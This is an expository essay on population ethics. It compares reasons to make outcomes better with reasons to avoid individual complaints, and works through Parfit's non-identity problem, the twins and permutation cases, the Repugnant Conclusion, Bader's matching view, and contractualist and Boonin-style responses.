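# Making the World Better and Avoiding Complaints: How Two Moral Reasons Conflict in Choices About Future People

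## Two kinds of moral reason and the choices in which they part

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that studies choices affecting who will exist, how many people there will be and how well their lives will go. Philosophers appeal to two kinds of moral reason in such choices. The first kind favours the better outcome, and is the basis of consequentialist theories, which judge acts by how good their results are. The second kind counts against leaving a particular person worse off than that person could have been. It matters most to contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon, who hold that we must be able to justify an act to each individual. When a choice determines who will exist, the two kinds of reason can favour different acts.

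When a choice affects only people who already exist, the two kinds of moral reason usually support the same option. In *Should Losses Count?*, Voorhoeve imagines a local council with money for one project. It can improve the park where Bob walks his dog or take down an old wall that blocks the sea view from Ann's house. The numbers show how well off each of them would be.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
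| Improve the park | 49 | 52 |
| Remove the wall | 79 | 48 |

If we consider only Ann, removing the wall makes the outcome better by raising her welfare from 49 to 79, and it also avoids the objection she would have if the council left her at 49. Bob has a reason to object to the removal, since he would lose 4 points, but Ann would lose 30 if the wall stayed. Total welfare is 127 without the wall and 101 with it, and the difference of 26 equals Ann's loss minus Bob's. In any choice between two outcomes that contain the same people, the difference in total welfare equals the sum of the losses people would suffer in the outcome with the lower total, minus the sum of the losses they would suffer in the outcome with the higher total.

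The agreement can still break down under a theory that considers only the largest individual loss instead of adding losses together. Voorhoeve describes 900 sick islanders, spread along a one-way coast road, whose health declines each day until a driver arrives with the treatment. On the first route, the driver reaches them in order, on days 1 to 900. On the second, the driver reaches islander 900 on day 2 and everyone else two days later than on the first route, so the waits run from 2 to 901 days. The wait at every place in the queue is a day longer on the second route. But the first route imposes the largest individual loss, because islander 900 waits 898 days longer than on the second, while nobody loses more than two days on the second. So even with a fixed population, whether the two kinds of reason agree can depend on how we combine people's losses. Choices about future people separate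 them in another way, which we need somewhat more exact terms to explain.

### Welfare, goodness and complaints

A person's lifetime welfare is a number representing how well their whole life goes for them. Greaves's *Population axiology* explains that zero usually marks the point above which a life is worth living and below which it is worth not living. The tables use precise numbers that can be compared between people, a simplification that makes the arguments easier to check. Real comparisons may be much less exact. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, assumes only that we can compare lives roughly.

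Anonymous goodness is how good an outcome is when we look only at the welfare levels in it and ignore who has which level. *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off than...* (Otsuka 2017) introduces the term and gives a simple test. If the levels in each outcome are ranked from highest to lowest, one outcome is anonymously better than another when it is higher at some position and lower at none. Often the test gives no answer. For example, two lives of 70 and 69 years are plainly better than two of 71 and 20, but the test can't rank them because the second pair has the higher top level. Such comparisons need a fuller theory, which might add up welfare, average it, or give extra weight to equality or to the worst off. On any of these theories, two outcomes with the same levels are equally good, whoever has which level.

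Complaints depend on the identities of the people affected. A complaint is the objection of someone who exists in the chosen outcome and would have been better off in another available one. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, treats these two conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Nobody, then, can complain of never having existed. As Otsuka puts it, a merely possible person is only the absence of a person, and an absence has no standing to object. On Voorhoeve's account, a complaint grows with the gap between what the person gets and the best that person could have had, and it is also larger when the person is badly off in absolute terms. The cases below require only the gap.

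In the tables that follow, each row is an outcome and each column is a person. Ω means that the person never exists in that outcome. This differs from a zero, because someone at zero exists and may well complain of not being at 10. We judge anonymous goodness by comparing the sets of numbers in the rows. We look for complaints by reading down the columns to find a person who has a number in the chosen row and a higher one in another row.

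### Who will exist, and how many

Parfit sorts choices by whether the same people would exist whatever we did and, if not, whether the same number would. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) illustrates these possibilities with three women and a disease that kills at forty but does no harm before then.

Ruth is already pregnant. Her child will live to eighty if she takes a painless treatment, and to forty if she doesn't. The same people will exist either way, so this is a same-people choice, like the council's. Such a choice can affect people far in the future. If I leave broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, I have harmed a child who would have walked through unhurt if I had buried the glass.

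Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the disease and live to forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Her choice affects which people exist, but not how many. Any child Sarah has would have the disease, so she must choose between having a child who lives to forty and having none. Her choice therefore affects how many people exist.

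A person is choice-independent if they will exist whichever option we choose, and choice-dependent otherwise. Ruth's child is choice-independent, while the children Clare and Sarah might have are choice-dependent. Many choices involve both kinds of people, including all three cases at the end of this section.

Clare would have a different child if she conceived in the later month. Each of us grew from a particular egg and a particular sperm cell. In a later month the egg would be different, and even a few seconds' difference in timing would almost certainly mean a different sperm cell. Philosophers disagree about how different a person's origins could have been, so Parfit claims only that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would in fact never have existed.

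Public policies have the same effect on a larger scale. By altering the details of daily life, they change whom people marry and when they have children. These changes spread from one generation to the next. Parfit finds it plausible that, one or two centuries after a community chose between two economic policies, nobody living there would have been born if it had chosen the other. He asks how many of us could truly say we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or motor cars. Effects on the number of people are harder to foresee, though some choices plainly have them. Greaves mentions decisions about having another child, paying for condoms in poor countries, and dividing life-saving resources between the young, who may still have children, and the old.

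### The non-identity problem

Parfit reports that most people believe Clare ought to wait. The child she would have now would never exist if she waited, and forty good years are not worse for that child than never existing. So the obvious explanation for the belief, that conceiving now would be worse for her child, fails. Parfit called the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such choices the non-identity problem.

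Parfit grants that waiting is better for "her child" if those words mean whichever child Clare has. He compares this to a general who always makes sure he is on the winning side. The general might do so by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, but only winning battles shows military skill. Similarly, the claim about "her child" can be true even though there is no particular child for whom Clare's choice is worse.

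His case of Depletion raises the problem for a whole community, which can either conserve certain resources or use them up. If it uses them up, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries than it would have been under conservation, and then much lower for many centuries. This policy isn't worse for any of the later people, because their lives are still worth living and conservation would have led to different people existing in their place.

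The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the problem to a conflict between the thought that "what is bad must be bad for someone" and the fact that any particular person's existence depends on many earlier events having happened just as they did. Together they seem to imply that we can hardly do wrong in choices that affect who will exist, as long as the resulting lives are worth living, and few people find that easy to believe.

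### Three cases

When we move from one outcome to another, the change in total welfare has two parts. One is the gain or loss to people who exist in both outcomes. The other is the welfare of those who exist only in the new outcome, minus the welfare of those who exist only in the old one. When there are just two options and every life is worth living, complaints depend only on the first part, while anonymous goodness depends on both. The two kinds of reason can therefore conflict when the second part is not zero. In the council's choice it was zero, so the change in total welfare equalled the first part. Each case below has two people in each outcome, so the question of whether a larger population is better does not arise.

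Rüger's first case is a permutation case. The choice is between two outcomes with the same welfare levels but partly different people, and only one of the outcomes gives someone a complaint.

| | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | Ω |
| B | Ω | 10 | 5 |

A and B each contain one life at 10 and one at 5. Their total, average and degree of equality are the same, so they are tied in anonymous goodness. But if we choose A, j has a complaint, because j is at 5 and could have been at 10. If we choose B, nobody has a complaint, because k could not have been better off and i does not exist. Moving from A to B raises j's level by 5, but the total stays the same because k's life at 5 replaces i's life at 10.

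Rüger sets beside this a non-identity case:

| | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | Ω |
| B | Ω | 5 | 1 |

Here A is better at the top place, 10 to 5, and at the bottom, 5 to 1, and its total is 15 against 6. Yet no one can complain about either outcome. The person who exists in both, j, has 5 whichever we choose, and i and k each exist in only one. The outcomes differ in goodness only because one contains i and the other contains k. We could even leave j out, as Campbell (2026) does in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, where the choice is between creating Bob at 1 and creating Carl at 10. Neither option leaves anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

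In each of these two cases, only one kind of reason favours an option. In Otsuka's twins case, the two kinds favour different options. You are going to adopt non-identical twins, due in a year. One of them will be Beth whatever you do. If you choose d1, Beth will have a syndrome that kills her at 50 but has no earlier effects, and her twin will be Ann, who lives to 71. If you choose d2, Beth will be free of the syndrome and live to 70. Her twin will be a different child, Cathy, who has the syndrome and dies at 50. All the years are equally happy and healthy, so the number of years can stand for lifetime welfare.

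| | Ann | Beth | Cathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 71 | 50 | Ω |
| d2 | Ω | 70 | 50 |

d1 contains 121 years of life and d2 contains 120. The rank test also favours d1, because its longest life is 71 years and d2's is 70, while the shortest life in both is 50. Beth, however, has a complaint of 20 years against d1. Nobody has a complaint against d2, because Cathy, who dies young in it, could not have lived longer, and Ann never exists in it. Choosing d2 gives Beth 20 more years but loses 21 by putting Cathy in Ann's place.

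Otsuka adapted the example from one of Parfit's, in which Ann's counterpart lives to 70 and the two outcomes tie. Ann's extra year turns the permutation case into a conflict. Without Cathy, someone might object to d1 for reasons unrelated to Beth's complaint, because d1 would have a larger population, much greater inequality, and the only life cut short at 50. With Cathy in d2, the populations are the same size, inequality is roughly equal, and each outcome contains one life cut short at 50.

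We might take three positions on these cases. If only anonymous goodness counts, we may choose either outcome in the permutation case, but we ought to choose A in the non-identity case and d1 for the twins. This fits what Parfit calls the No-Difference View, that it makes no moral difference whether a worse outcome is worse for the same people or contains different people. If only complaints count, we ought to choose B in the permutation case and d2 for the twins, and we may choose either outcome in the non-identity case. If both count, as pluralists hold, we ought to choose B in the permutation case because of j's complaint, and A in the non-identity case because it is better. The choice for the twins then depends on whether Beth's twenty years outweigh a loss of one year in the total, as Otsuka believes they do.

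## The view that only the goodness of outcomes counts

The view that only goodness counts combines two claims. The first is that the goodness of an outcome is always anonymous, meaning that it never depends on who has which level of welfare. The second is that we ought to bring about the best available outcome, or one of the best if several tie. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that Beth's complaint makes it wrong to choose the better outcome for the twins. Most of the debate is about goodness, so we begin there.

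Ordinary impartiality supports judging outcomes anonymously. If a doctor can add ten years to one patient's life or five to another's, swapping the patients' names makes no difference to which result is better. Nebel (2019) argues that anonymity can conflict with the idea that no outcome beats another without being better for some particular person. This can happen even when the same people exist in both outcomes, provided that some lives are neither better than each other nor equally good. Suppose that a pianist's life and a surgeon's life are like this, and that a small improvement to either would not make it better than the other. In one outcome Ann is a pianist and Bob is a surgeon. In the other they exchange careers, and each has a slightly better life in the new career than the other person had in it. The exchange is not better for Ann or for Bob, because neither person's new life is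 better than their old one. But the second outcome contains a better pianist's life and a better surgeon's life, which seems enough to make it better.

### The two medical programmes

Being impartial between people who will exist anyway and people who may never exist is a further step. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, supports that step with an example from public health. Two rare conditions, J and K, are the only causes of a certain disability. A woman who has J during pregnancy will have a child with the disability unless she takes a simple treatment. A woman who has K when she conceives will also have such a child. K cannot be treated, but it always disappears within two months. We can afford only one programme. Pregnancy testing would find the women with J and treat them, while preconception testing would find the women with K and advise them to wait. Either programme would reduce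 the number of children born with the disability each year from 2,000 to 1,000.

| | Mothers with J | Mothers with K |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy testing | 1,000 children without the disability | 1,000 children with it |
| Preconception testing | the same 1,000 children, with it | 1,000 different children, without it |

If we choose preconception testing, the children of mothers with J have a complaint, because treatment would have spared them the disability. The children of mothers with K would have no complaint if we chose pregnancy testing, since their lives are worth living and their parents would have had different children under the other programme. Parfit tries to make this the only difference between the programmes. In his example, the effects on parents are equivalent, and testing could not begin for a year, so none of the children has yet been conceived. The people we could have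 cured never find out, since knowing might make the disability harder to bear.

Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. More of the people he knew agreed than disagreed, though surveys have since given a fuller picture. He argues that, since we can afford only one programme, the same number of people will have the disability whichever we cancel. We could have cured one group and not the other, but this doesn't make either group worse off than the other would have been. So we should prefer pregnancy testing only if the children of mothers with J have a stronger claim to a cure. Parfit thinks they don't. They are luckier, because we can treat their condition, but the other children would have an equal claim if we could cure them.

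Parfit's judgement about the programmes is an instance of the No-Difference View. If preconception testing would succeed in even a few more cases, he would judge it the better programme.

An opponent is likely to resist the step from luck to claims. Perhaps the children of mothers with K would have an equal claim if we could cure them, but we can't, and a person whom nobody could help may have no claim to help. Parfit could answer that the healthy children their mothers might have instead matter just as much, but that is the point in dispute. The argument is therefore not a proof, and its force depends on whether the two programmes still seem equally worthwhile when we consider the details.

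Parfit also explains why complaints seem to matter in themselves. When the same people will exist whatever we do, lowering the quality of life is the same as making people worse off, so almost all our moral experience fits both descriptions. The two differ only when different people would exist, and Parfit thinks that in those cases it is the loss of quality that concerns us. He compares the principle that it is bad to affect people for the worse with the claim that it is wrong to enslave white people. That claim is true, but its restriction to white people has no moral importance.

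The No-Difference View has a consequence that some people find insulting. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother had been fourteen when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times*. He was glad to be alive despite a difficult childhood, and was outraged by the implication that it would have been better if he had never existed. Parfit replies that the politician did imply this, and was right. If it would be better for a girl to wait and have a different child later, it is still true after she has a child early that waiting would have been better. But it doesn't follow that the man's existence is bad, or that his mother, who loves him, is irrational if she has no regrets.

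### The permutation and twins cases

The permutation case has the same structure as the medical programmes. Only j could have been above 5, but being at 5 is no worse for j than for k. We may therefore choose either outcome on the No-Difference View.

In the case of the twins, the view implies that we ought to choose d1, because it contains one more year of life in total. The same would be true if d1 contained only one more day, since on this view Beth's complaint has no weight.

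That conclusion also requires the claim that we ought always to choose the best outcome, which Parfit doubted in his last paper on the subject. He compares two outcomes. In one, Jack lives to 70 and Jane to 80. In the other, Jack lives to 71 and Sally to 60. The first is better, because Jane's twenty additional years outweigh Jack's one. Now suppose we face the choice when Jack is 70 and about to die, and Jane and Sally are merely possible people. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack. But he insists that this would be a case in which we ought to make things go worse, because the goodness of an outcome can't depend on when we compare it with another.

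So someone can accept anonymity about goodness and still reject the No-Difference View about what we ought to do, as Rüger does. But Parfit warns that if each generation gives small benefits to people who already exist rather than larger benefits to later people, the generations may together wreck the Earth.

### Impersonal value and the Repugnant Conclusion

On one explanation, an outcome's goodness doesn't depend on who is in it because welfare has impersonal value, meaning that it makes the world better wherever it occurs. Rüger describes this as comparing outcomes from the point of view of the universe. We combine the welfare levels in an outcome by some rule that treats every position alike, so it makes no difference who occupies which.

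In *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, Arrhenius compares outcomes without asking who is in them, but he does not accept this explanation and considers "impersonal view" a misleading name for the approach.

The simplest rule, which adds up welfare, runs into difficulty when the number of people can vary. Parfit gives an example with these numbers:

| | People | Welfare of each | Total |
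|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Z | 100 billion | 1 | 100 billion |

Everyone in A has a wonderful life and everyone in Z has a life barely worth living, but Z has a hundred times the total well-being. This is an instance of what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit compares the total in such a population to the milk in a vast heap of bottles that each contain a single drop.

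Other rules avoid the conclusion but have problems of their own. If we rank outcomes by average welfare, adding a miserable person can be an improvement. Ten people at −100 have an average of −100, and adding an eleventh at −50 raises it to about −95. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up the total. With a critical level of 2, each life in Z counts as −1, so Z is bad overall. But then adding someone whose life is barely worth living makes the world worse.

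These problems are about how many people exist, while the No-Difference View is about which people exist. In the permutation and twins cases, each outcome contains two people, so the ranking is the same whether we add up their welfare, average it, or subtract a fixed amount per person before adding. It would therefore be a mistake to reject the No-Difference View merely because one way of extending it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

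Theories that give existing people priority can also have similar implications. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley notes a version within a single life, in which a very long life that is barely worth living at each moment is better than a much shorter, wonderful one. Whether a theory implies this depends on how it combines the value of the moments in a life, not on how it treats possible people.

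### Benefits to people who might never have existed

In 1984 Parfit thought that only an impersonal principle could explain why Clare should wait before conceiving. By 2017 he considered this a bad mistake, because many people think that morality's concern with welfare must be about what is good or bad for people. He now tried to accommodate that belief without giving up the No-Difference View.

Parfit's explanation relies on what he calls existential benefits. If someone comes to exist and has a life worth living, this is good for that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. The usual objection is that a benefit must make us better off than we would otherwise have been, and that never existing is not a way of being badly off. Parfit accepts the second point but denies that benefits have to be comparative. Having friends is usually better for us than having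 none, but that comparison is not what makes friendship good.

Parfit thinks that bad lives make the point clearer. If Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist, it would be worse if he existed, and the natural explanation is that his life would be bad for him. We can say this without claiming that never existing would have been better for Sam, since there would then have been no Sam for it to be better for. But if a life can be bad for someone without being worse for them than never existing, a life can also be good for someone without being better for them than never existing.

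Parfit then proposes the Wide Principle, that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have benefited the people in that other outcome. Eighty years of life would benefit a later child more than forty years would benefit the child whom Clare could conceive now. In the permutation case the two outcomes benefit people equally, and d1 benefits the twins slightly more. So the Wide Principle has the same implications as the No-Difference View in these cases, without appealing to the good of the universe.

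In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Bader objects that goodness can favour an option only if that option is better than the alternative. If someone never exists, nothing is good, bad or neutral for that person, so there is nothing to compare a good life with. The objection is strongest when the choice is between creating someone and creating no one. In the choice between Clare's two possible children, each option includes a life, and Bader accepts that we can compare the two.

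When outcomes differ in how many people exist, the Wide Principle needs a further distinction. An outcome may benefit people more collectively, by giving them a larger total benefit, or individually, by giving each person a larger benefit. In 1984 Parfit considered only the collective version, and rejected it because it seemed to imply the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2017 he combined the two in the Wide Dual Principle, according to which a larger total benefit makes an outcome better in one way and larger benefits to each person make it better in another.

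Some comparisons are then easy. It is better for N people to exist at 100 than for 2N to exist at 50, because the total is the same and each person has more. It is better still for 2N people to exist at 100. Parfit finds it harder to compare N people at 100 with 2N at 75, where the larger population has a total of 150N instead of 100N but each person has a quarter less.

Parfit is more confident about A and Z. The total in Z is a hundred times larger, but each person in A has a thousand times as much. He thinks the difference per person matters much more, so Z is worse.

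The comparison does not yet refute the Repugnant Conclusion, which claims only that some population of barely worthwhile lives is large enough to be better than A. If we keep each life in Z at 1 and multiply the number of people by a thousand or a million, A's advantage to each person stays the same while Z's advantage in total welfare grows. To resist the conclusion for every population size, we have to limit how much a growing total can count against a great loss in the quality of life, and the Wide Dual Principle does not by itself set that limit. Parfit, who submitted the paper unfinished the day before he died, acknowledged that the value he gave to larger totals might become a premise in more complicated arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. He thought we might also justifiably believe that no increase in the total could outweigh such a loss when the benefits come in lives of much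 lower quality.

### Matching positions across outcomes

Bader offers a way to accept anonymity without accepting impersonal value or existential benefits. He thinks that only what is good for people matters, but also that an impartial judgement should stay the same if we change who occupies which position, even if the change brings in merely possible people. This is the viewpoint of no one in particular, which he distinguishes from the view from nowhere. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, we can match each person in one with a person in the other and add up the gains and losses.

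For the twins, we might match Beth with herself, for a gain of 20 in going from d1 to d2, and Ann with Cathy, for a loss of 21. Or we might match Ann with Beth, for a loss of 1, and Beth with Cathy, for no change. Both matchings give a net change of −1, as any one-to-one matching must, because the net change is the difference between the two totals. Bader's ranking is therefore the utilitarian one whenever the two outcomes contain the same number of people.

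When two populations differ in size, someone in the larger one has no match in the smaller one. We could still compare the outcomes if we accepted comparativism, the claim that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Bader rejects this claim because he thinks "better for" is a relation between two lives, and someone who never exists has no life to compare. He concludes that populations of different sizes are not comparable at all.

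Rüger tests this with three outcomes:

| | i | j |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Ω |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | Ω | 10 |

A and C contain one person each, so Bader can match i's life at 1 with j's life at 10 and conclude that C is better. But B contains two people, so he can't compare it with either of the others. Compared with A, B gives i an extra 9 and also contains someone else with a life at 10. It is hard to accept that replacing i with a happier person makes things better, but making i equally happy and having the other person as well does not. Such gaps would be very common in real choices, since one additional person in a population of billions is enough to prevent a comparison.

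*The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare* (Harney 2023) describes a partial answer from Bader's unpublished work. Bader compares the smaller population with every group of the same size within the larger one. In Rüger's example, i and j in B are each better off than i in A, so Bader would say that B is "meta-better" than A. By the same method, a population of lives barely worth living is meta-worse than a smaller one of excellent lives, so Bader's view can guide our choices away from the Repugnant Conclusion.

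Rüger replies that B seems simply better than A. The method also gives mixed results when the lives in the larger population differ in quality. Suppose i could exist alone at 5, or at 10 with j at 1. The second outcome is better for i, and j's life is worth living. But the group containing only i, at 10, is better than the original population, while the group containing only j, at 1, is worse.

Thornley raises a different difficulty, using an imaginary operation that divides a person's brain and places each half in a replica of her body. Without the operation, Anna will have a life at welfare level 80 and then die. With it, she will have a period at 70, after which two people continuous with her, Lefty and Righty, will each have a further period at 100. If only Lefty survived, the operation would plainly be good for Anna, and it is hard to see how Righty also surviving could make it bad for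 her. But because the operation increases the number of people, Bader can't rank the outcomes. Thornley thinks a theory meant to be concerned only with what is good for people should imply that the operation is an improvement.

Harney has three objections to theories that compare the lives of different people in this way. One concerns people without a match, including those with miserable lives. If Ivy will suffer terribly in one outcome and never exist in the other, we can't use matching to conclude that the outcome with Ivy is worse. Bader has a separate principle for bad lives, based on the thought that shortening them would always be better.

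Harney's second objection is that matching removes the difference between harming someone and replacing them. He compares two pairs of outcomes, all of which contain one very good life and one moderately good one. In the first pair, a permutation case, one person has the very good life in the first outcome and the moderately good life in the second, and nobody is better off in the second. In the other pair, the two outcomes contain entirely different people. Harney thinks that making someone worse off in the first pair must count for something, but Bader has to treat both pairs as ties. Bader defends this by appealing to impartiality. Harney replies that ordinary impartiality tells us not to care whether the person we benefit is Sarah or Stefan, but doesn't tell us to ignore whether we are benefiting or harming anyone at all.

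This objection applies to every version of the No-Difference View. Parfit would reply by citing the medical programmes example, where he thinks the difference between harming and replacing does not matter. Neither side has an argument here that would persuade someone with the opposite intuition.

Harney's final objection applies only to the matching approach. If we can create either Happy or Very Happy, neither outcome is better or worse for either of them. The gap in welfare is between two people, and it isn't good or bad *for* anyone. Yet Bader claims to base his ranking entirely on what is good for people. He might reply that each life is good for the person who has it, and that one life is good to a greater degree. Harney answers that Bader then has to explain why Happy's welfare counts when the alternative is Very Happy, but not when the alternative is that nobody exists, even though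 Happy's life would be the same in both cases.

### People as containers

Bader developed his theory in response to the familiar objection that utilitarianism treats people as containers for welfare, so that we can replace one person with another at no loss. He argues that on the impersonal approach, we want there to be happiness, but not for the sake of the people who will be happy. It isn't enough to add that happiness is also good for them. Someone may know that a painting is beautiful and still value it only because beautiful paintings fetch high prices. Similarly, someone who accepts an impersonal theory can take account of what is good for people but value it only because it makes the world better.

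Defenders of impersonal value could reply that a person's happiness makes the world better because it is good for that person. Bader answers that adding a happy person makes the world impersonally better without being better for anyone, so impersonal goodness can't always come from what is good for people. That answer works only if nothing can be good for someone without being better for them than the alternative. Parfit denies this. Anyone who accepts existential benefits can say that the added person's life improves the world because it is good for that person.

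Someone can also care about people for their own sakes and still be indifferent between two outcomes. A parent who can rescue only one of two children may have no reason to choose one over the other, but doesn't regard them as interchangeable. Similarly, a defender of the No-Difference View can regret Beth's early death in d1 for Beth's sake, and Cathy's in d2 for Cathy's, while thinking that neither death is worse.

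The worry about replacement seems more serious when a life is cut short. If we count only the total, it would be just as good for Tom to die at forty and Dick then to live for forty years as for Tom to live to eighty. Parfit thinks it better for Tom to live to eighty, because the same sum of benefits is better when fewer people share it. The Wide Dual Principle thus allows us to prefer Tom's longer life without appealing to any complaint he might have.

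Even if the container objection succeeds against impersonal value, it does not show that Beth's complaint matters. Bader presses the objection strongly, but in same-number cases he ranks outcomes by their totals, as an impersonal utilitarian would. To support d2, we need the further claim that it matters in itself whether a particular person is worse off than they could have been.

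## The view that only complaints count

If complaints are the only moral reasons, an act is wrong only if someone can object to it on their own behalf, and Beth's lost years settle the choice for the twins. This view is attractive because people who act wrongly usually owe somebody an apology, and it is strange to call an act wrong if it wronged nobody.

### Adams on creating less than the best

Leibniz held that a perfectly good God would create the best of all possible worlds, and by a utilitarian standard he was right. Adams (1972), in *Must God Create the Best?*, sets that standard aside and asks whether a creator would wrong anyone by making a less excellent world. Only God's creatures could be wronged, since God made everyone else.

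Adams first argues that the creatures God leaves uncreated have no complaint, because merely possible beings have no rights and nobody can be unkind to them. Adams takes talk of duties to future generations to mean that people may well exist later and that, if they do, we will have wronged them by acting in certain ways. Such duties can't include a duty to bring those people into existence.

Adams argues that God could create a world other than the best without wronging the creatures he does create. He imagines a world in which every creature has a life worth living and is at least as happy as it would have been in any other world, though none of them would have existed in the best world. None of these creatures would have been better off if God had chosen differently.

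Adams also considers a creature who would have been happier in some other world. It might say that God should have given it better circumstances, even at another creature's expense, but Adams regards this as a demand for special treatment. Or it might appeal to the principle that God should never create a world in which some creature is less happy than it could have been elsewhere. Adams supposes, for the sake of argument, that only the best world satisfies this principle. If God had followed it, the complaining creature would never have existed, and so could not have gained from it. Beth's objection is stronger, because if we follow the principle she would appeal to, we choose d2, where she exists and lives twenty years longer.

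Critics answered Adams with a human example. A couple have become so interested in children with severe intellectual disabilities that they want one of their own. They take a drug that damages their reproductive cells and conceive a child with such a disability. They love the child, pay for everything it needs, and help it develop as far as it can. The child is happy on the whole. Because the disability comes from the child's genes, a child conceived without it would have been someone else.

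Adams grants that the couple act wrongly, but denies that they wrong the child. Its life is worth living and it could not have had a better one, so he can't see how they have injured its interests or violated its rights. He thinks we feel otherwise because the parents ought to feel guilty and the child gives their guilt a focus, and because we tend to confuse the case with injury during pregnancy, where the child could have been healthy.

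One explanation of what the couple do wrong is that we must not knowingly create a being less excellent than one we could have created. Adams replies that a man who breeds goldfish does nothing wrong, although he could have bred dogs. He also thinks it would not be wrong for parents to have a normal child, even if a drug could give them a different child with superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness. The goldfish example has little force against Parfit, because his claims are about people. The drug example is better, but Adams admits that many may disagree with him about it.

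He prefers a narrower principle, which forbids us to have children whose capacities we know will be notably below the normal human level. He bases it on a duty to God, who has purposes for human life that we ought to respect. The parents therefore owe it to God, rather than to their child, to act differently. Someone who thinks every wrong must be a wrong to some human being can't use this explanation, and must either show that the child has a complaint or accept that the parents do nothing wrong.

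### Justifying an act to each person

Scanlon's contractualism is the most developed theory on which complaints are fundamental. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We owe this kind of justification to people who will be born as well as to those already alive. A person can reasonably reject a principle only for a reason of their own, such as the burden it would put on them or how unfairly it would treat them. Scanlon accepts that there are impersonal values, and that the beauty of a canyon may be a reason to protect it, but nobody can reasonably reject a principle simply on the canyon's behalf.

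Almost any principle burdens someone, so not every burden is a good reason to reject a principle. Scanlon holds that I can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens me if every alternative would burden someone else much more. In the council's choice, Bob can't reasonably insist on keeping the wall, because Ann would then lose far more than he would lose without it. We reach this result by comparing Bob's loss with Ann's, without working out a total.

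When many people are affected, this method differs sharply from adding up losses. Scanlon describes a man trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, receiving very painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will end in an hour, and waiting until then would do him no lasting harm. If we add up the viewers' small disappointments, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. But missing fifteen minutes of football is not as bad for any one viewer as an hour of agony is for him, so Scanlon concludes that we must rescue him at once.

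Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, connects this resistance to adding with the separateness of persons. Suppose your child has a painful disability, and treatment would mean moving to the city, where the child would lose friends and the comfort of nature. You may move if the child will gain more than it loses. Now suppose you have two children, and the burdens of the move would fall on the one without the disability. Comparing the totals is no longer enough. Steuwer finds it plausible that you may move even if that child would lose somewhat more than the other would gain. A gain can compensate for a loss within one life, but one child's recovery does not compensate the other for losing friends.

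Steuwer traces this thought to Richard Price, who in 1758 objected to treating the happiness of many people as if it belonged to a single being. The thought is easy to exaggerate. C. S. Lewis observed that when two people have equally bad toothaches, nobody feels a pain twice as bad, and he inferred that the worst one person can suffer is all the suffering there could ever be. A second person's toothache would then add nothing to the suffering in the world, which is very hard to believe.

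Scanlon does let numbers count when the burdens are equal. He argues that if we can save either one stranger or two, we must save the two. Otherwise the second of them could object that we would have acted the same way if she had not been there. But his method of comparing losses one at a time has trouble with Voorhoeve's islanders. It requires us to choose the second route for the sake of the last islander, even though that route lengthens the wait at every place in the queue.

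### What follows in the three cases

With two options and only good lives, we can state the view simply. An option is permissible if the largest complaint against it is no greater than the largest complaint against the alternative. (When there are more options, the comparisons can conflict, and Abelard Podgorski has proposed settling them by a kind of tournament.)

| | Complaint against the first option | Complaint against the second option | We may choose |
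|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation case | j, 5 | none | only B |
| Twins case | Beth, 20 | none | only d2 |
| Non-identity case | none | none | either |

Many people agree with Otsuka that we should choose d2, and they may take this as support for the view that only complaints count. But if only complaints count, we should choose d2 even if Ann would have lived for five hundred years and Beth would have lost a single day. Ann's life can't count against d2, however long it would have been, because she doesn't exist in d2.

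In the non-identity case the view gives no guidance. Clare may conceive now, and a community may choose Depletion as long as nobody who would have existed under conservation ends up worse off. Scanlon could say that his theory covers only what we owe to each other and that we may criticise such choices on other grounds. That would protect contractualism as an account of one part of morality, but anyone who gives this reply no longer believes that only complaints count. Others have tried to respond without giving up that claim.

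### Boonin's acceptance

David Boonin accepts that these choices are not wrong, though his own example, which Crisp quotes in a blog post, makes that hard to accept. Wilma has decided to have a baby. Her doctor tells her that a child conceived now will have a disability that makes life substantially worse, though still well worth having. If she takes a tiny pill every day for two months before conceiving, her child will be healthy. The pill has no side effects and her insurance will pay for it. Wilma finds this a little too inconvenient, throws the pills away and conceives at once.

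If Wilma had taken the pills, she would have conceived two months later and had a different child. Boonin's argument then needs only two principles, which Algander states in *Asymmetry and Non-Identity*: an act that harms no one wrongs no one, and an act that wrongs no one is not wrong. Wilma has made nobody worse off, so she has done nothing wrong.

Boonin suggests that we resist this conclusion out of habit. In ordinary life, when someone's choice leads to a person being badly off, that person could usually have been better off, and we find it hard to keep in mind that Wilma's child could not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this suggestion seems to conflict with our experience, since people who fully understand the distinction still think Depletion wrong. That reply is not decisive, because two equal lines can still look unequal after we have measured them. But we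 can confirm with a ruler that the lines are equal, and Boonin has no similar check on our judgement about Wilma. The judgement fits Parfit's explanation just as well, that we were concerned all along about the lower quality of life.

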